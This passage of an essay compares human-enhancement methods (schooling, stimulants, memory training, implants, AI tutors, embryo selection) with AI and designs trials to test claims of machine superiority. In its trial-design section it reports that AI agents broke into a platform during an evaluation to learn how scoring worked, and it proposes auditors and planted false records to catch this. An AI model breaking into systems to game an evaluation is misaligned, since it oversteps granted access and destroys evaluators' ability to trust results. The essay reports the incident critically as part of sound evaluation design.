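Some studies compare people who had the same test score as children but then spent different numbers of years in education. Others use changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. Young men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, so researchers could compare those from areas that had made the change with those from areas that had not. The remaining studies use the cutoff date for starting school,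 because two children born a few days apart on either side of it can differ by a whole year of schooling.

| Comparison | Gain per extra year | Average age at the later test | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same childhood score | 1.2 points | 63 | Shrinks from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83 |
| People affected and unaffected by a new law | 2.1 points | 48 | No sign of fading |
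| Children born either side of a school-entry date | 5.2 points | 10 | No study tested the children as adults |

The 5.2 points probably overstate the lasting benefit. In those studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of subjects that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, but only 3.8 on other tests. The Norwegian reform's effect of 3.7 points a year was unusually large for a reform of its type, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*.

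The 1.2-point estimate is doubtful for a different reason, which *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises about higher education. If two groups of 12-year-olds all scored 110 and one group later went to university, the future students' true average might be 112 and the others' 108, because luck affected the scores. At 60, the graduates would be four points ahead even if university had done nothing for them. Spread over three years of university, that gap would look like a gain of 1.3 points a year, about the size of the whole estimate.

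It is less certain that schooling raises general ability than that it raises test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether it raises general ability, because most of the studies they reviewed used separate tests and did not estimate a general factor. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared scores from age 11 with scores from about age 70, and found that education was linked to specific skills and not to the general factor. Specific skills can still be valuable, since an official who reasons better about numbers will probably read a budget better even if her other abilities do not improve.

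Schooling also seems to help different children about equally. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that the effect of schooling did not depend on the children's genetic scores or their families' social position. More schooling would therefore raise intelligence overall without closing the gaps between children.

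The difficulty for premise 3 is that senior officials usually have a lot of education already. The studies of new laws are about teenagers who would otherwise have left school early, and nobody knows whether a seventeenth year of education adds as much as a ninth. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also knew of no study that had tested whether the points people gain from education improve their work or health. Schooling is the best-supported way to raise intelligence scores, but there is little evidence that it would improve the decisions of people who already run things.

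### Drugs

Some students and employees take stimulants hoping to think better. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested three of these "smart drugs" on 40 people aged 18 to 35. Each participant came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which one was given at each visit.

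The participants then had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. Starting with the item worth the most per kilogram can give the wrong answer. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the choice is between a 6 kg item worth $66 and two 5 kg items worth $50 each. The 6 kg item is worth the most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for the others, which are worth $100 together. With a dozen items, there are too many combinations to try, so people need a method. Bowman and colleagues chose the task because many everyday problems, such as planning a delivery route, are difficult in the same way.

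The drugs made people try harder. With methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved about six more items in and out of the knapsack. On it, they spent nearly as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. But the drugs didn't make people more likely to find the best answer, which they found about half the time. The knapsacks they chose were also worth slightly less on average. Each move added less value because they started with a more random selection and searched less systematically.

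People who searched most efficiently on the placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, which suggests that these drugs may not improve the best decision-makers.

The trial was small and tested single doses on one kind of puzzle, so a drug might still help with other work. In another trial, by Franke and colleagues in 2017, 39 chess players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. All three drugs made them think for longer, but their overall results did not improve, and they lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers left out those games, the players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate. Slower, more careful thought may therefore have some value where there is no clock.

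*Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reviews other trials and concludes that smart drugs have no general effect. For example, a pooled analysis of methylphenidate trials found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or in planning and self-control. Any benefit would presumably end when the drug wears off.

### Memory training

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the digits in a sum. People with better working memory tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so training it looked like a promising way to raise intelligence. In the n-back task, a common training exercise, the player watches a series of letters and presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one shown, say, three letters earlier. The exercise gets harder as the player improves.

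Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Their results, which *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises, fall off steeply with distance from the exercise:

- On tasks the same as or very similar to the training, people improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, equivalent to 12 IQ points.
- On other tests of working memory, they improved by about 0.3, or between 4 and 5 points.
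- On reasoning, vocabulary, reading and arithmetic, the average gain was below 0.1, or less than 1.5 points.

Even the small gain in reasoning may not be real. According to *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people in each group, and in four of these the comparison group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. If trained people gain two points and untrained people lose four, the measured benefit is six points, although training can't explain the untrained group's decline. The paper also reports a new randomised trial, which found no benefit over another activity or over doing nothing.

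Memory training therefore raises scores without raising intelligence, much as practice on one type of puzzle can do for an AI model.

### Brain stimulation and implants

The cheapest form of brain stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking, although other researchers disputed their method. Repeated sessions with an alternating current have done better. In a 2022 study by Grover and colleagues, people aged 65 to 88 had 20 minutes of stimulation on four days in a row and still remembered more words from a list a month later. The result is useful for older people, but recalling words is a narrow ability.

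Implants can reach the brain more precisely, but so far researchers have given them to people with serious medical conditions. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) tested brain stimulation in 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. When a program predicted that a patient was about to fail to store a word, it stimulated the brain, which raised later recall by about 15%. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had enrolled 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Its device lets people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about movement.

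For someone who can't move, this is a very large improvement. It does not yet give them abilities that healthy people lack, since most people can already move a cursor by hand. Testing whether an implant can make a healthy person more intelligent would require brain surgery on people who don't need it, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve that with so little evidence of a benefit.

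### AI tutors

Teaching by AI could improve people and use machines at the same time. Three randomised trials from 2026 had very different results.

Teachers in Sierra Leone led eight weeks of lessons using an AI tutor based on Google's Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that the lessons raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained the most.

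In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the teaching website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of whether they will choose to use one than of how much it could teach them.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. They found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. One possible explanation is that students let the tutor do thinking that they needed to practise, and then had to take their exams without it.

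Averaging these three numbers would be a mistake because the trials measured different things in very different places. The Sierra Leone result also can't be converted into four IQ points (0.26 × 15), since the pupils practised mathematics and then took a mathematics test. The trials do suggest that results depend heavily on how people use the tutor, as a teacher was in charge in the one clear success.

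### How embryo selection works

Parents who use IVF often have several embryos and have to choose one. Embryo selection for intelligence uses genetic information to make that choice:

1. Doctors collect eggs and fertilise them. A typical cycle produces about five viable embryos.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA.
3. A program calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of thousands of common genetic variants. Each variant's weight comes from large studies of how often people with high test scores carry it.
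4. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score, and doctors transfer it to the womb.

Nothing in this process changes an embryo's genes. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

$$G = m_N \times 15\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

- $r^2$ is the share of the differences in IQ among people in general that the score can predict. If it is 10%, the predicted IQs of the whole population have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points.
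- The 2 is there because brothers and sisters differ less than strangers do. Embryos from the same parents have only half the genetic variance of the population, so the spread of their predicted IQs is 4.7 ÷ √2, or about 3.4 points.
- $m_N$ is how far the highest of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

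The gain is about 5 points with ten embryos (1.54 × 3.4), compared with about 4 with five and about 8 with a hundred. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

Many transfers also fail, and the parents then use the next embryo on the list. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain from ten embryos falls from about 5 points to just under 4.

### Estimates from 2.5 points to 11.5

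Published estimates differ mainly in how accurate they assume the genetic score is. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that predicted 4.3% of the differences in IQ among 919 young Greek men. The study simulated embryos by combining the DNA of pairs of real people. The best of ten embryos was about 3 IQ points above average, and the best of five was about 2.5 points above.

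In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points in predicted IQ among siblings, which requires a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ. No such score existed in 2014, so their estimate shows what might become possible, not what parents could expect then. Even so, they thought selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years.

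| Source | Share of IQ differences explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 3 points |
| Worked example above | 10% | 5 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, company claim in 2026 | 19% | 7 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
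| Shulman and Bostrom, assumed future score | 50% | 11.5 points |

These are averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ who chose the best of ten embryos using a score that explained 15% of the differences in IQ, much better than the score they actually had. The child's IQ would be 106 on average, with a 95% chance of being between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of being below 100.

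The researchers also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Genes predict height far better than they predict IQ, but in most of the families the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

### What companies claim

Parents can already buy these predictions from Nucleus Genomics, which offers them for height, eye colour and intelligence, among other traits, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). In September 2026 the company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, said that a new model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents would be unlikely to choose the lowest without the prediction. Compared with an average embryo, the expected gain is about 7 points with ten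 embryos and 5 with five.

A rival company, Herasight, has claimed gains of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains why such companies have to test their scores on siblings. A score can pick up variants that are common in rich families but don't affect intelligence. Those variants will seem to predict IQ among strangers, but they won't help parents choose between their own embryos, which would all grow up in the same family. Herasight's score passed this test fairly well, with an effect between siblings 88% as large as its effect among unrelated people. But the company kept part of its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check how well the score predicts IQ.

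Nucleus's claim of 7 points and the upper limit of 6 in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* measure different things. The limit applies to ordinary test scores, which are partly luck. Nucleus corrected for luck to estimate the effect on underlying ability. It used a short test from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and only about 61% of the variation in scores on that test reflects lasting differences between people. If the tests behind the limit were about as unreliable, the same correction would raise it to nearly 8 points. Seven points is therefore possible, but it would mean that Nucleus had already captured about four-fifths of what such a genetic score could ever predict. That deserves some suspicion until other researchers have replicated the result.

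Even if the claim is true, parents could easily misunderstand it. In September, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. A rough calculation supports the watchdog. If siblings' abilities have a correlation of about 0.5, as researchers usually find, a score as good as Nucleus claims would pick the more intelligent of two embryos about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ten embryos, the score would usually miss the most intelligent one.

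Other critics doubt that clinics should offer the service at all. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that this kind of screening "should not be used clinically at this time". *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the data come from modelling, not from children. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that the scores work less well for people whose ancestry is missing from the data. Nucleus, for instance, tested its score on siblings of European ancestry.

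### More embryos, or edited ones

Selection could achieve more if parents had hundreds of embryos. Researchers are trying to make eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, which would remove the limit on how many eggs a woman can produce in a cycle. Shulman and Bostrom thought that this technology could allow very large changes, partly because a laboratory could breed several generations of cells and select the best each time. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made this way, but the method is still experimental in humans.

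Editing would go further, by changing the variants in an embryo directly. In an invented example where each favourable variant adds 0.2 IQ points, 50 successful edits would add 10. But if each edit has a 1% chance of causing serious damage somewhere in the DNA, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Few parents would accept that risk for 10 IQ points. To bring the total risk below 1%, each edit would have to be about 50 times safer.

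Editing embryos also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence directly, while selecting them does not. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to a child together, so a score can use one variant as a marker for a neighbour that has the effect. This is harmless in selection, because the embryo usually has both, but editing only the marker would not change intelligence. If half of the 50 edits missed the variant that matters, the gain would be 5 points, but the child would still face the risks of all 50 edits. Many variants also affect several traits, so a change that raises intelligence might also raise the risk of a disease.

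The first attempt to edit children's genes had only one target and still went badly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and they probably differed from cell to cell. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that would benefit from better technology, told SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

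Any child would then have to grow up. If parents chose an embryo in December 2026, the child would be born in 2027, could enter the US House of Representatives in 2052, at 25, and could not take office as an elected president until January 2065. If the parents had to wait for safe editing, their child could reach these offices only later.

### How large the gains are

None of these methods has produced a person beyond the existing human range. If Nucleus's claim is right, a couple whose children would average an IQ of 130 could raise that average to 137 by choosing from ten embryos. About one person in 150 already scores that high.

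Small gains could still matter if a whole population had them. Adding 7 points to everyone's IQ would roughly quadruple the number of people above 145. But fewer than 3% of American babies come from IVF, so even if all of them gained 5 points, the average for all babies would rise by less than 0.2 points. An extra year of school adds about 2 points, so keeping teenagers in school for two or three more years would add as much to each of them as embryo selection might, and schools already reach nearly everyone.

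Premise 3 therefore depends on how much enhancement its defenders want. Schooling has shown that citizens can be made slightly more capable, without anyone having to invent a machine first. But nobody has demonstrated an enhancement that makes people surpass the most intelligent humans alive, so defenders who want that much face the same objection they raise against AI. Machines do exceed every human at chess and some kinds of mathematics, while no enhancement has taken anyone past the best unenhanced people at anything comparable.

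People also already differ in intelligence by much more than these gains. The highest scorer among ten randomly chosen adults has an IQ about 23 points above average, three times the gain Nucleus claims from choosing the best of ten embryos. An employer who wants a more intelligent official can hire one who starts next month.

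## Tests that could settle the question

Nobody can test premise 2 as people usually state it, because "more intelligent than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or by how much. When Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Gary Marcus offered to bet against him, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). *2025 in AI predictions* rated Musk's forecast "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to grade. Victor Taelin was willing to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. Few people would accept that definition, but it made his forecast easier to grade, and the forecast was wrong.

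A testable claim has to specify the machine, the people it is compared with, the task, the budget, the margin and the date. For example, someone might predict that by June 2028 a particular model, at a cost of at most $20 a file, will be at least five percentage points more accurate than experienced loan officers at identifying which firms will miss a payment.

### Tests that people named in advance

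A test is more convincing if someone proposed it before anyone knew the result. The Riemann hypothesis was an informal test of this kind. In October 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems (Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*).

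Marcus's tests are much more detailed. In 2022 he listed five tasks and said a machine would have to do at least three of them to count as AGI. The tasks were to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk to bet on this list, but he did not reply.

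In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on a longer list of ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges will decide the result, and each task may use roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

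| Test | Who named it, and when | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Sutherland, October 2024 | Met, with a mathematician's guidance |
| Learn to drive in about 20 hours | LeCun, March 2024 | Not met |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Marcus, June 2022 | Not met |
| Match an untrained eight-year-old at physical tasks | LeCun, November 2026 | Not met |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Met for the small ARC-AGI-3 games |
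| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human involvement | Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Open to dispute |

LeCun's driving test covers both how well a machine drives and how quickly it learns. Waymo's record on city streets is evidence only about how well it drives. A 17-year-old has had about 100,000 hours of training, even if we count every waking hour of their life. According to NDTV, LeCun wrote that Musk has billions of hours of training data, which is at least 10,000 times as much, so the teenager still learns far faster.

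The dispute over discoveries is about how much human help to allow. A model supplied the main ideas for November's method of connecting networks, but people chose the problem and checked the answer, and the judges might not call the result paradigm-shifting. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at whole research projects. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents never recommended acceptance when they reviewed their own work, yet they kept pursuing unpromising ideas.

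Some people, including both experts van Rooyen interviewed, regard self-improvement as the decisive kind of unaided research. In September Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. A clearer test would remove supervision for, say, three months and compare the resulting model with one that a supervised team built on the same budget.

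### Where the standards moved

Musk lowered his standard from AI smarter than any one human to a single proof. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he had already announced the singularity months earlier, in the summer. If so, the proof can't have been his test.

Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking and other physical tasks from Marcus's list because progress in hardware is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This made the list easier for AI, but they also made it harder by adding three tasks: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it has to manage at least one of these three. He could therefore lose the bet even if a machine matched the median adult at everything that doesn't require a body. When Marcus objected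 in November that Claude had needed guidance, he was applying an existing condition of the bet, which required discoveries to be made with little or no human involvement.

At least some mathematicians wanted an explanation all along, although Sutherland's remark had mentioned only a proof. Before the Riemann proof, James Maynard told Scientific American that he would be delighted with a proof from an AI, provided he could understand it. Mathematicians who seemed to raise the standard afterward may therefore not have done so. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, for example, complained that the proof does not answer "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

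LeCun has kept the same driving test since 2024. He posted the comparison with an eight-year-old two days after Alpöge's announcement, so it is less convincing as a test set in advance, but Marcus's kitchen test from 2022 covers some of the same abilities.

Another weakness of tests like these is that people tend to choose tasks that are hard for people. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A test of whether machines can replace wedding planners should therefore have them plan weddings.

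### The "human obsolescence" criterion

Another approach is to look at whether people still have anything to add. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible definition of superintelligence on which a system performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". For a single kind of decision, the quantity to measure is

$$G = A_{\text{machine with people}} - A_{\text{machine alone}}$$

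where each $A$ is the share of decisions that turn out to be correct. The machine meets the criterion if $G$ is close to zero or negative.

Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition, partly because people who use AI well might continue to contribute until machines were far beyond human level. They also thought the name could mislead, since people would still be needed to get results they find worthwhile from the machine.

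The criterion has two further problems. A machine can meet it without being any good. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin, so people add nothing to a machine that guesses heads or tails, and $G$ is zero. A machine can also meet the criterion because people use the machine badly. If they override too many of its correct answers, $G$ is negative, even though they might help under better rules.

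A trial should test whether the machine alone beats people who have their usual tools, and whether people can improve the machine's results under the best known way of combining the two. If the machine wins, that would show it is better at that task. If people also can't improve its results, that would show they are no longer needed for the task.

### A trial with four arms

Suppose a bank lends to several thousand struggling firms, of which about half will miss a payment in the next six months. It has to decide which of them should get help from an adviser, and wants to help those that would otherwise miss one. (If only 5% were going to miss a payment, someone who always predicted "no" would be right 95% of the time.) It could compare four ways of deciding:

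- Loan officers alone, with only the firm's file.
- Loan officers with ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets, a search engine and the bank's scorecard, but no language model.
- The machine alone.
- The machine with loan officers, under rules that earlier experiments have shown to work well.

The bank assigns each file to an arm at random, and each officer to one of the three arms that include people. It seals every answer until the six months are over and meanwhile treats all the firms alike, so that no prediction can affect its own outcome. The bank learns what happened to every firm, so the test avoids the gap in the bail records.

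The outcomes haven't happened yet, so they can't have contaminated the model's training data. Before the test starts, the bank publishes its definition of a missed payment, the model version and the planned analysis. Otherwise it could try several definitions afterwards and report the one that gave the result it wanted.

Each arm gets the same allowance, say $20 a file, for staff time, computing or both. An arm need not spend it all. In the research study that R&D World describes, neither agent used half of its $3,000. The bank should also report results for larger budgets. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a machine that needs $80 of computing a file to win now might need $20 next year.

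Both people and machines might cheat. Officers could consult a chatbot on their phones, so they should work in a supervised room. Machines can be harder to supervise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an investigation by METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. An outside auditor should therefore keep the payment records on a separate computer and log everything the machine does. The auditor could also plant a file of false records where only a cheat would find it, and check whether any arm's answers match it.

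### How many decisions the trial needs

If officers with tools are right about 80% of firms and the machine is right about 85%, a small trial could easily miss the difference. The number of decisions needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, here 0.80 and 0.85.
- 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level. If the arms were equally good, the trial would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time.
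- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference if it is real.

The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 decisions per arm and 3,600 in all.

The bank needs more files than this if it plans three comparisons between arms, because it should then use a stricter significance level for each. That raises the requirement to about 1,200 per arm. It also needs more files if some officers are better than others, because 20 decisions by one officer reveal less about officers in general than 20 decisions by different officers. If each officer in an arm judges 20 files, and the results of any two files judged by the same officer have a correlation of 0.05, the arm needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times the original number, or about 1,760.

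The bank can save effort by giving every arm the same files. If the officers are right and the machine wrong, or the reverse, on only 15% of files, about 470 files are enough to detect the five-point difference, before allowing for differences between officers.

Showing that people are obsolete, meaning that they add nothing to the machine's accuracy, takes far more decisions than showing that the machine is better than they are. A small trial can miss a real gain, so the bank has to rule out any gain large enough to matter. If it sets that limit at two percentage points and the machine is right 85% of the time with or without people, it needs about 5,000 decisions in each of the two machine arms.

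### How many fields a general claim needs

Even a perfect trial of loan decisions would show nothing about medicine or teaching. To support a general claim, researchers would have to draw fields at random from a list that neither AI companies nor their critics had written. If a machine is superior in only 90% of the fields on the list, its chance of winning in all $n$ randomly chosen fields is $0.9^n$, which falls below 5% at 29 fields. Winning in all 29 would therefore be good evidence that the machine is superior in more than 90% of the fields on the list. Supporting a claim about 95% of fields would take 59 wins without a loss, and 99%, which is perhaps what "virtually all" should mean, would take 299.

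These numbers hold only if each trial gives the right answer. If each trial had 80% power, a machine that really was five points better in every field would win all 29 only about one time in 650. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,200 decisions per arm, or nearly 130,000 for two arms in 29 fields. This would be expensive, but governments and companies already spend far more on AI than it would probably cost.

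A broad test can disprove a general claim even without a programme on this scale. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an exam from professionals' real assignments to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported in July that the agents completed about one task in four. The models of that time had clearly not reached the predicted level, but newer ones may do better, and the predictions still have a year to run.

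### What would count against superiority

Failure on new tasks would be the clearest evidence that a machine is not more intelligent than people. If it beat people on published files but lost to them on a bank's unreleased files, its apparent superiority would probably come from familiarity with the test. It would also count against the machine if it won only after engineers had spent weeks preparing it for each field, since people would then be supplying some of its generality.

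Continued gains from human help would count against obsolescence, but the machine could still be better than people. Two good doctors may reach better diagnoses together than either does alone, even if one is clearly better. As a check, researchers could replace the loan officers with a second AI model of equal cost. If it improved the results as much as the officers did, the gain would come from having a second opinion, not from anything specifically human.

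A trial with 900 separate files could also miss a weakness that appears only over time. Nick Bostrom compared working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit who is "always" on "their first day at the job", because models do not keep learning from their work. To test this, the bank could run the trial for two years and give every arm the results of its earlier predictions. If the officers improved and the machine did not, the machine's initial advantage might disappear.

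A lasting plateau in machine performance would count against forecasts of superhuman machines, but it would not disprove any superiority a machine had already shown. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. If that growth continued for three years and machines still trailed good professionals in most of the sampled fields, it would be hard to argue that further growth of this kind would soon close the gap. A score that stops rising because it has reached 100% shows only that the test has become too easy.

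### A matching test for enhancement

Defenders of premise 3 should also name a method, the gain they expect and a date. They could use the same loan files and randomly assign officers to receive either the enhancement or a convincing substitute, such as a placebo for a drug or equal hours of ordinary training for a memory exercise. The bank would test everyone a year later on work unlike the exercises, since practice alone can raise scores.

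The trial would probably have to be larger, because the likely gains are smaller. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 81% takes about 24,600 decisions per group, before allowing for differences between officers. To show that enhancement had taken people past the existing human range, the enhanced officers would also have to beat the best unenhanced ones. The bank should use earlier files to pick the best unenhanced officers, so that luck in the trial doesn't decide who counts as best.

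The most useful version of the trial would compare four groups of officers, who would have enhancement, the machine, both or neither. If enhancement added five points when officers worked alone but nothing when they had the machine, it would be a poor reason to delay using the machine. If it helped officers spot the machine's mistakes, the two would work best together. Such a trial could test schooling, drugs and tutors within a few years, but children from selected embryos could not take part for about two decades.

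### Where no trial can decide

Some choices depend on values. If a government can afford either a hospital or higher pensions, a minister and a machine may recommend different options, and no later event will show which of them was right. Researchers could ask citizens which recommendation they preferred after hearing the arguments, but citizens might choose the machine's because it argued more persuasively. Researchers can still test the factual predictions behind the advice, such as how many patients the hospital would treat.

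Other outcomes arrive too late for a trial to measure. A pension reform that affects today's 25-year-olds can't be fully judged until the 2060s. Early signs such as savings rates help, but relying on them means assuming that they predict how people will live in retirement, and a trial that ends in 2028 can't check that assumption.

A single event such as a war provides too little evidence to show whether a machine or a human has better judgement, even when the outcome is clear. If a machine puts the chance of war at 70% and a general puts it at 50%, the outbreak of war favours the machine's forecast by only 1.4 to 1. The outbreak also doesn't show what would have happened if the government had followed different advice. Researchers could instead collect many smaller forecasts about troop movements and negotiations, which would show who understands the situation better. They could not use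 past wars for this, because the machine's training data includes how those wars ended.
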